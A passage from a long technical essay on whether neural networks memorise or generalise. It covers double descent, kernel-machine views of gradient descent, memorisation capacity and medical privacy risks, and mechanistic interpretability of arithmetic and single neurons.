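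The blog version of *Deep Double Descent* used gradient descent to fit a polynomial of degree 1,000 to noisy samples from a cubic, and the result tracked the cubic closely. A reader pointed out that the way the polynomial was written made its high-degree terms small, so training favoured the low-degree ones. In a correction, Nakkiran and colleagues removed this preference and raised the degree to 10,000, which gave a fairly smooth curve with narrow spikes. This curve was still much better than a polynomial of degree 20, which had barely enough freedom to fit the points, so error still fell after the peak. Double descent therefore persisted even though the fit had gone from a good approximation of the cubic to something closer to memorising individual points. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, work through a similar example and describe the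 favourable case as fitting the low-degree parts first and using the high-degree parts to absorb the noise.

Something similar may happen in networks. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. All three learned the correctly labelled images first and the mislabelled ones later, and by the end they fitted both. Only the largest showed double descent, so an exact fit alone wasn't enough. In its deeper layers, the representations of mislabelled images had moved away from those of correctly labelled images of the same class, and the test images it classified correctly resembled the correctly labelled group. The network seems to have stored the mislabelled images somewhat separately from whatever it used to classify the others. It could have used a general rule for those, or a blend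 of many neighbouring training images in which the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones.

The polynomial's penalty is in plain view, whereas a network's biases come from its architecture and training, and nobody fully understands them. Wilson thinks that they favour solutions that take little space to store. A standard bound says, roughly, that with probability $1-\delta$

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

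where $C$ is the number of bits needed to store the trained model and $n$ is the number of training examples. The bound is useless if $C$ is more than about 2.9 bits per example. Writing down a random label from ten classes takes about 3.3 bits, so a model that merely memorised random labels would get no guarantee. Wilson cites a refined bound of this type that guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. Such a network must have a much shorter description than a file of its training images. Whether anyone could read that description is another matter, because a compressed file is usually harder to understand than the original.

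### Networks as kernel machines

The interpolation view has a better argument than double descent. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that one can write the output of any model trained by gradient descent as a sum over its training examples. A kernel machine is a method that compares a new case with each stored training case, using a similarity function called a kernel, and adds up the results. Domingos's formula has the same form:

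$$y(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,K(x,x_i), \qquad K(x,x_i) = \int \nabla_w y(x)\cdot\nabla_w y(x_i)\,dt.$$

Here $x$ is the new case, the $x_i$ are the training cases, $b$ is the model's output before training, and $a_i$ reflects how much error the model made on case $i$ during training. The gradient $\nabla_w y(x)$ lists how much a slight change to each weight would change the output for $x$. Two cases are similar, by this measure, if the same adjustments to the weights affect both.

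The proof mostly tracks how training changes the output for $x$. Each training step changes the weights slightly to reduce the error on the training cases. A change made to reduce the error on case $i$ also alters the output for $x$, by an amount that depends on how well the gradients for $i$ and $x$ line up. Adding up these alterations over all of training gives the formula, which is exact when the steps are infinitely small. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended it to the training methods used in practice, which take steps of finite size, though their proof assumes smoother units than the common ReLU.

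Domingos took this to mean that deep networks memorise their training data and use it directly for prediction. If so, Elton would be right about the mechanism, and the faithful explanation of any output would be a very long list of weighted training cases.

But the formula also applies to models that have learned a simple rule. Take a model with one weight, $y = wx$, that starts at $w = 0$ and learns from the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, with answers 2, 4, 6 and 8. Training brings $w$ to 2, so the model gives 20 for an input of 10. The kernel is proportional to $x \cdot x_i$, and one can work out how much each training case contributed to the 20:

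| Training input | Contribution to the output for 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 8/3 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 32/3 |

The list is accurate, but "it doubles its input" describes the mechanism just as faithfully and is much shorter, since the model is a single weight equal to 2. The list may also mislead. More than half of the output comes from the case 4, but without that case the model would still have learned to double its input and would give 20. The kernel's "similarity" also doesn't measure closeness, since it makes 4 more similar to 10 than to itself. A kernel machine therefore interpolates locally only if its kernel shrinks with distance. Domingos makes a related point about sine waves, whose peaks can be far apart as inputs but close together as gradients.

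The formula also differs from an ordinary kernel machine in that the numbers $a_i$ depend on the new case $x$, as Domingos acknowledges. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found this dependence hard to interpret. In their tests on simple tasks, the kernel helped them understand the networks' predictions, and the networks extrapolated perfectly. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its outline, the networks failed on shapes too different from those in the training set. This is close to what Elton expects for complex data.

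The main objection is that the network learns its kernel, though there is a special case in which it doesn't. If a network is extremely wide and starts from weights on a suitable scale, training barely moves any individual weight, so the gradients, and therefore the kernel, stay as they were at the start. Theorists call this the lazy regime. A lazy network is an ordinary kernel machine whose measure of similarity was fixed before it saw any data. But Lavie and colleagues say that practical networks often operate far from this limit, and Guo and colleagues point out that the best networks consistently beat their fixed-kernel counterparts by wide margins.

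Several theoretical papers from 2026 try to describe what changes when a network isn't lazy. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) finds that training adds new components to the kernel that depend on the function the network is meant to learn. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) derives guarantees from the features of the trained model. Unlike fixed-kernel theory, it can account for cases in which training reduces the number of dimensions that matter. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the kernel came to reflect the classes that the network was learning to tell apart.

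Domingos would reply that training only selects from features that the architecture already makes available. Guo and colleagues also describe networks in terms of memory, saying that a network stores information about its training examples and retrieves it by learned similarity. But the learned similarity then determines much of the network's output. Suppose training has made two objects similar whenever they have the same shape, as in the networks that Pandey and colleagues trained on video. Then "it retrieves similar examples" and "it classifies by shape" could both be true of the network, but a user would learn far more from the second.

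Feature learning doesn't prove Elton wrong either. The learned features could be thousands of small, nameless patterns, many of them specific to the training data, as Elton suspects. Theory can't yet settle this. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) treats it as an open question which features a deep network learns and when they generalise better than fixed ones.

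## How much of their training data do networks store?

Elton's argument starts from networks that fit every training example exactly. A network can do this only if it has room to store the examples or finds rules that predict them. Researchers can now estimate how much a network can store, and large language models have far too little room for all their training data.

### Bits per parameter

A model that outputs a passage from its training data hasn't necessarily memorised it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model can correctly add two numbers without having seen the sum before, and therefore defines memorisation in terms of compression. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A standard coding method can use those probabilities to store a text $x$ in about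 $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so a text takes fewer bits when the model predicts it better.

To separate memorisation from generalisation, Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands for the general patterns in the data. For real text, this can be a larger model trained on much more of it. What they call unintended memorisation is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference:

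$$\text{mem}_U(x) = \log_2 \max\{p_{\text{trained}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\} - \log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the trained model needs 200 or more, it has memorised none of it.

"How much do language models memorize?" measured capacity by training small models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down, and no rule could shorten that. As the training set grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, held about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from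 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text with duplicates removed, memorisation rose as the training set grew, until the data filled the model's capacity. Memorisation then fell as the models came to rely on general patterns, and the second descent in double descent began at about the same point. Models trained on the largest sets could still complete some training passages word for word, but they completed unseen passages about as often, so the researchers attribute this to generalisation.

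Morris and colleagues give the example of a modern language model with 8 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, these hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they estimate take up about 7 terabytes on disk, nearly 2,000 times as much.

That ratio is only a rough guide, because text is compressible. Spelling, grammar and stock phrases are largely predictable, and a model that has learned them doesn't need to store them again for each passage. The 7-terabyte figure may already reflect some of this compression, since it works out to less than half a byte per token and plain text usually takes several bytes. But even if general patterns could predict 99% of the 7 terabytes, the remaining 70 gigabytes would be about twenty times what the model can hold.

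Other estimates of capacity vary a good deal. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, stored only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter from random strings of zeros and ones. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies underestimated capacity for large datasets because they trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. In their own experiments, the width a one-layer transformer needed to store random facts grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, up to about 50,000. However, the model also had a table with a row of numbers for every entity, and this table grew with the number of facts, so the result doesn't show that each parameter can store more and more information.

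The exact figure hardly matters for the 8-billion-parameter model. Its parameters take up about 32 gigabytes at full precision, so they can't store more than that, which is less than half a percent of 7 terabytes.

The same arithmetic applies to FaceNet, Hasson and colleagues' face-recognition example. Recording which of 8 million people appears in a picture takes about 23 bits, or 4.6 billion bits for 200 million pictures. At 3.6 bits each, FaceNet's 140 million parameters would hold about a ninth of that. The 3.6-bit figure comes from a different kind of network, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests FaceNet couldn't have stored an identity for each picture. If it tells most of its training faces apart, it must do so largely through features that many pictures share.

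### From storing examples to representing features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, showed what the change from memorising to generalising can look like inside a network. They used artificial data in which each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, standing for 10,000 features that an input might have. Each feature was absent 99.9% of the time, so a typical input had about ten. The network had to squeeze each input $x$ into two numbers, $h = Wx$, and then reconstruct it:

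$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b).$$

Because $h$ has only two numbers, one can plot it as a point on a page.

When the training set was small, the training examples formed a regular polygon, with one example at each corner. The directions the network gave to individual features had no apparent pattern. Each corner of a polygon lies further out in its own direction than any other corner does, so the network can use the threshold $b$ to suppress every example except the right one.

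With 5,000 or more examples, five of the features instead formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. The network still reconstructed its inputs poorly, since two numbers can't represent 10,000 features, but what it learned also worked for new inputs that contained one of the five.

Henighan and colleagues measured the change by calculating how much of the two-dimensional space each example had to itself:

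$$D_i = \frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat h_i \cdot h_j)^2},$$

where $\hat h_i$ is $h_i$ scaled to length 1. If $T$ examples are evenly spaced around a circle, each has $D = 2/T$, and the small training sets gave this value. They calculated the same quantity for features. It was small for all of them when there were few examples, and large for just five when there were many. In between, neither examples nor features formed a clean pattern, and test error peaked, although the data contained no wrong labels.

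This is a toy model, and its authors called the work very preliminary. But it shows that the length of a faithful account can depend on the amount of training data. For the same network trained in the same way, the account is a list of examples when the dataset is small and a list of five features when it is large.

Two outside researchers repeated the experiment. Adam Jermyn found the same three stages, but features became dominant at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the test error in the middle stage was far higher. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn still found double descent with a tenth as many features, and also with other measures of error.

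Jermyn then asked what determines when features take over, and found that it depends on how often they occur. Features appeared once the training set contained each of them about ten times, which takes about 10,000 examples at the original rate of one in a thousand. Jermyn also tested whether the changeover happens because the penalty on large weights eventually makes it impossible to fit all the examples into the polygon, but changing the penalty didn't move the changeover. The pattern was less tidy in networks with more than two hidden dimensions.

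Jermyn also trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network stored the repeated example and four general features, instead of five general features. So one network can store a particular case and represent general features at the same time.

### Room to memorise isn't enough

Capacity alone does not determine whether a network memorises its training set. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this on small transformers learning division modulo a prime number $p$, which is arithmetic on a clock with $p$ hours. They trained each network on half of the possible problems and tested it on the rest. When $p$ is 113, the training set has 6,328 problems, and listing the answers as if they were random takes about 43,000 bits. These networks stored about 0.785 bits per parameter, so one with 55,000 parameters should have had room for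 all the answers. Networks with well over the necessary capacity still generalised immediately.

Song and Ye's explanation is that the rule was quicker to learn. They timed how long each network took to solve new problems with 99% accuracy, and how long it took to fit an equal number of random answers. The second time depended mainly on the fraction $f$ of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

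$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\,e^{11.1 f} \text{ passes through the data.}$$

A network needs about 3,100 passes through the data to memorise them if they would fill half its capacity, but only about 37 if they would fill a tenth. Larger networks also learned the rule faster, but the speed-up was smaller than for memorisation. Above a certain size, networks memorised the training problems first and generalised only later.

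The network size at which the two times crossed predicted this change well across ten primes (rank correlation 0.988), but the change typically came at about 32% fewer parameters than predicted. The gap also varied with the training settings, so the method can't yet give exact predictions for other networks. The result does suggest that a network with plenty of room to store its training data may still generalise if the rule is quick enough to learn. The rule for modular division is short and exact, though, and the data that Elton has in mind may contain few rules like it.

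### Rare passages in large models

A language model trained on trillions of tokens can't store them all exactly, but it can store some. *Apertus* (2025) tested an open language model of the same name, trained on 15 trillion tokens, with 10,672 passages from old books. The model closely reproduced 22 of them, all from works that occur many times in the training data, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. Its training used a method meant to limit word-for-word recall, so other models may well reproduce more.

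Repetition isn't always necessary, however. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined passages of at least 50 tokens that two open models had copied from their training data. Depending on the model and the prompt, 14% to 20% of these passages began with text that occurs only once in the data. These percentages don't measure what share of all rare passages the models had stored. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also found that Pythia, a family of open models, had memorised both rare and duplicated sequences. Changing a small set of influential parameters could remove memorised sequences, which suggests that some of the storage is fairly concentrated.

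Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with random strings show how a network might store something it has seen only once. Partway through training, the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones. They counted a string as memorised if the network predicted 90% of its bits. The networks memorised the new strings faster than the first set, and the largest one-layer network learned some of them after a single presentation. The part of the network called attention had learned a general way of representing any string, which could be reused for new ones, while other layers stored the particular strings.

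A faithful account of a large language model would therefore have to include some passages from its training data. But it couldn't consist mainly of passages, because the model doesn't have the capacity to store most of them.

### Small medical datasets

Medical and scientific networks often have few training examples and train on them many times. Elton's network for finding the L1 vertebra, for instance, had at most 249 training scans. The same can happen when developers adapt a large language model to a special task with a small dataset. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured about 2 memorized bits per parameter in one of the small add-ons used for this, and describes its estimates as lower bounds.

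Memorisation is most visible in networks that generate medical images. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained such generators on four collections of between 242 and 10,000 scans. They had each generator produce as many scans as it had trained on, and looked for any that resembled a training scan more closely than scans of different patients usually resemble each other. On average, the generators had copied 37.2% of their training scans. Two experts checked the same 125 copies, and one rejected 15 and the other 13. Among the copies they accepted, one expert classed 26 as exact apart from changes such as rotation or contrast, and the other classed 61 that way. They judged that the rest had small structural differences. Exact copies were most common among the coronary CT scans (16 and 22 out of 25).

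Generators memorised a much smaller share of their training data when they had more of it. After 3,000 passes through the data, a generator had memorised about 54% of 5,000 X-rays, compared with about 18% of 20,000. With fewer passes through the 20,000, the figure was below 6%. Showing the network flipped and slightly rotated versions of each X-ray also reduced memorisation, from 33% to 6% in the collection of 10,000. Some of the remaining copies had a missing wire or a blurred letter in the corner. Dar and colleagues suggest that the network may have been averaging the different versions of a scan, which would literally be local interpolation.

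Results also differ between types of scan. In *RELICT-NI*, a study of generated brain images, raters judged 90% of the head CTs to be replicas of training scans, but only 10% of the MR images of blood vessels.

Memorisation is harder to recognise when the output is a diagnosis. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a network trained to continue patients' health records. Given only age and other basic details, the network revealed almost nothing about sensitive diagnoses. Given more of the record, it sometimes predicted them correctly, but it may have soundly inferred them from the record. It predicted HIV for one patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. It also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old with a history of falls. The researchers flagged this as possible memorisation,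 although heavy drinking is a common cause of falls.

A more direct test is to train networks with and without a given patient and compare their outputs. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, trained 200 networks on random halves of the patients for each of seven medical datasets. These networks probably had room to memorise. One dataset has 224,313 chest X-rays, each labelled for 14 conditions, or about 3.1 million bits of labels if each is a yes or a no. The networks had about 1.5 million parameters, enough to store 5.4 million bits at Morris and colleagues' rate. But Knolle and colleagues took the usual precautions against overfitting, such as keeping the version of each network that did best on unseen patients.

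For each record, researchers calculated how well a network's confidence in the correct answer reveals whether the record was in its training set, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty. Most patients scored close to 0.5, so including a patient's record had hardly changed the network's confidence about that patient. A few scored close to 1, and more did so with larger networks. On a collection of skin images, no patient scored 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but about one in ten did with a much larger one that had also been trained on millions of ordinary photographs.

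The exposed patients tended to be unusual. In networks trained to judge breast density, mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. A faithful explanation of a diagnosis is therefore most likely to depend on an individual training record when the patient is unusual, and doctors may most need a general reason in those cases.

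## Do networks compute with general rules or with many local heuristics?

A language model that can't store most of its training data must predict new text in some other way, but estimates of its capacity don't show how. It could use general rules or many heuristics, which are narrow rules that give correct or nearly correct answers on only part of the inputs. Researchers have examined the parts of a few trained networks and tested their explanations by changing those parts. Arithmetic is a good place to start because the answers are easy to check and there are several quite different ways to reach them.

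### A network that adds on a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 7 is 3 on a 12-hour clock. They used a 113-hour clock and trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

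By then the network was treating each number as an angle. For a number $a$, it computes $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. When $k$ is 1, these are simply the coordinates of hour $a$ on a round dial. The network then combines the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

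This gives the position of the sum on the dial. Finally, the network scores each possible answer $c$ as $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

On the 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and −0.5. By the angle-addition identities, the cosine of the sum is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the sine is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so the sum is at 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The answer 3 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

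With 113 hours, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so on a single dial a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network avoids this problem by using five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which amount to five dials with the hours in different orders. Each dial has its own near misses. For instance, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998 on the dial for 14, but its total across all five dials is only about 1.4 if they count equally, against 5 for the right answer.

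Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with its formulas. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using only one of the five dials explained at least 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. Replacing those neurons with their formulas didn't change accuracy, and it raised the measure of error that training minimises by only 3%. Keeping only the five dials in the outputs lowered that measure by 70%, so the idealised method adds slightly better than the network does. When the researchers removed the dials from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than random guessing.

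The same account explains the late jump in accuracy. Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues tested how well the network did with only the five dials and how well without them. For about the first 1,400 passes, it memorised answers. From then until pass 9,400, the trigonometric method gradually took over on the training sums, while performance on new sums stayed poor. Accuracy on new sums jumped afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the remaining memorised answers. Without that penalty or something similar, the networks never generalised.

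Other networks learn modular addition differently. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues named the method above the "clock", found an alternative that they called the "pizza", and showed that one network can run several methods in parallel. The pizza method starts from the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. For 8 and 7, that point lies at 225°. Doubling the angle gives 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, so the answer is again 3. But when two numbers are almost opposite each other, the halfway point is close to the centre of the dial and gives only a weak signal. The clock method doesn't have this problem.

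"It finds the midpoint and doubles the angle" is a correct description of a network that uses the pizza method, but it leaves out a lot, including how the neurons double the angle. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) cites evidence that they do this by numerical integration, which means approximating a smooth curve by adding up many small pieces. A much longer account of what each neuron contributes would also be correct.

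### How language models do arithmetic

The networks in these studies did only modular arithmetic. Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text. Two teams that examined some of the same language models have described very differently how those models do arithmetic.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) on problems like 226 − 68 that covered all four basic operations. To find the parts that mattered, they ran a model on one problem, replaced one part's output with its output on a different problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept 96% of its performance when they set all but the identified parts to their average values. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough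 for accurate answers.

Most of these neurons followed simple patterns. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others depended on only one of the two numbers, for example on whether it was even. Several patterns together can determine the answer, even though none does so alone. For 226 − 68, one neuron might raise the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those from 120 to 160, and a third those ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, would get a higher score from all three.

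Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their program compared the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation with a list of such patterns and matched 91% of the neurons, though an overlap of 60% was enough to count as a match. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy, which started at 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

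They also compared 50 problems that the smaller Llama model got wrong with 50 that it got right. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong, so a shortage of heuristics didn't cause the errors. But the heuristics gave slightly less total support to the correct answer on those problems.

The 96% figure shows that the researchers found the right parts of the model, but it doesn't measure how well the heuristics describe what those parts do. Testing that would require replacing the neurons with the heuristics and checking whether the model could still calculate. The main experiments only switched neurons off.

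Kantamneni and Tegmark came closer to a test of that kind. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got between 77% and 98% right. They found that the models represent a number roughly as a position on a ruler combined with positions on four dials, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100. For the number 37, the dials are at 1, 2, 7 and 37. In symbols, nine quantities describe a number $a$:

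$$a,\quad \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\quad \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

The researchers tested this by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then overwriting its representation of that number with a version built from the nine quantities for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21 units, compared with 8.34 for the model's own complete representation and only 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. The nine quantities worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where a standard compression method of the same size did better.

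In GPT-J, the dials for the two numbers move to the end of the sum, neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce the dials for the answer, and later layers convert these into a number. GPT-J could complete 80% of the sums with about 1% of its neurons. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to those neurons with formulas based on the dials, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. They conclude that the models use a form of the clock method. But they couldn't isolate the addition itself, the step that turns the dials for $a$ and $b$ into the dials for $a+b$.

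The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that reads the dial with a period of 10 will be active when the answer ends in certain digits, and one that reads the dial with a period of 100 will be active over a range of answers, so a plot of their activity would look like a set of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models represent numbers periodically, but they think this is only part of a mechanism that includes many other heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the clock may be one of several methods that a model uses together, and they found weaker evidence for it in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. The two groups still disagree about whether the model first works out a single representation of the answer that later neurons read, or whether many neurons each contribute partial information about the answer based on the original numbers. Kantamneni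 and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that would settle this.

Neither account fits local interpolation very well. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 treats 226 − 68 and 900 − 740 alike, although they are far apart as inputs, so it isn't blending neighbouring cases. But if Nikankin and colleagues are right, Elton's conclusion could hold without the premise of local interpolation. A faithful account of how a Llama model subtracts would list thousands of small rules, and a reader would learn very little from it about how subtraction works.

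### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suggest that conventional training tends to make networks messier inside than they need to be. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and gives its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull. Because the only inputs are positions, one can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture and see how the network builds up the skull.

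The two networks had the same outputs but very different internals. The evolved network nearly had one part for each property of the picture, with little interference between them. Kumar and colleagues call the conventionally trained network *fractured* and *entangled*. Fractured means that information about a single concept is split into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. Entangled means that things that should be independent affect each other, as when the neurons that change hair colour in an image generator also change the leaves in the background. They compare such a network to badly written software in which someone has copied the same code into many files. When they varied the weights, the evolved network was much better at producing meaningful variations on the picture.

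Any rule that reproduces the skull has perfect output fidelity for both networks, but a faithful account of the mechanism would be much longer for the fractured one. That counts against a simple version of Elton's argument, in which complicated data force a complicated account. The data were the same for both networks, and the difference in length came from how people had produced each one.

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models are fractured too, but their study supports this only by analogy. A network that draws one picture never has to handle a new input, so training may put little pressure on it to reuse the same part in different places. The modular-addition network was trained with a penalty on large weights and had to answer sums it hadn't seen, and it ended up with a single method for all of them. Kumar and colleagues also don't claim that gradient descent always produces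 fractured networks, and they describe their work as a position paper meant to start a discussion.

### What single neurons do

Until recently, most researchers thought the individual neurons of large networks were too hard to interpret, because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated features. So researchers turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as combinations of a few features from a large learned list, and studied those features instead of neurons.

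*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that this was mostly unnecessary. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition. The essay estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

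The best-known muddled neuron, from an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed shapes. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (*Hindustan Times*, 2026) reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann. Other neurons seem to start by detecting one thing and come to detect additional, related things during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

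Cammarata also trained improved versions of the early image network at sizes that varied by a factor of 300. A single neuron might cover many kinds of car in the smaller networks but split into neurons for specific cars in the larger ones. This result is closer to the "crisp abstractions" that Olah had expected from larger networks than to the brittle features that Elton saw in 2020.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar view with a different method, which examined what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John, two topics that seem unrelated if one looks only at what activates the neuron. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about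 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

A plausible label for a neuron may still describe it poorly. Someone told that a neuron detects pointed shapes might not predict that it responds to pool tables. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, therefore tested whether descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The task was made easier by comparing against random text, which is usually about something else.

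A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its activity with activity simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, though only in the range where the neuron was strongly active. Strong activity does seem to matter most. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92% of neuron activity in a newer Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

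How many neurons count as readable depends on how broadly a single job is defined. Cammarata mentions a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study and now works at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). The apparent progress is also hard to measure. In 2023, Cammarata's project judged only 1.7% of the neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL interpretable, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that this can't be compared directly with the 90% for Qwen. A fairer comparison is with Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, although the tools and standards had also changed.

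Nanda also worries that nobody can be sure they know everything a neuron does, the *Hindustan Times* reports. A neuron that responds to pointed shapes might play quite a different role when certain other neurons are also active. For the same reason, Cammarata and Kumar and colleagues could both be right. Every neuron in a network might have a clear meaning while the network still spreads its handling of a single concept over hundreds of them. Kumar and colleagues complain that studying a few neurons at a time draws attention away from problems in the network as a whole.

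If the new findings hold up, they weaken one part of Elton's argument, the suspicion that a faithful account would consist largely of patterns we have no names for. They do much less to shorten the account. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons. Describing each one in ten words would take about 3 million words and still wouldn't explain how the neurons work together.

### Short in whose terms?

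The length of an explanation also depends on the terms available to the person writing it. When researchers applied the analysis used for modular addition to networks that multiply, the networks seemed to use every frequency instead of a small set, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from the analysis. It finds that a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 uses exponents to turn multiplication into addition.

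The trick is easier to follow on a clock with 7 hours. There, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to that power, on the 7-hour clock | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

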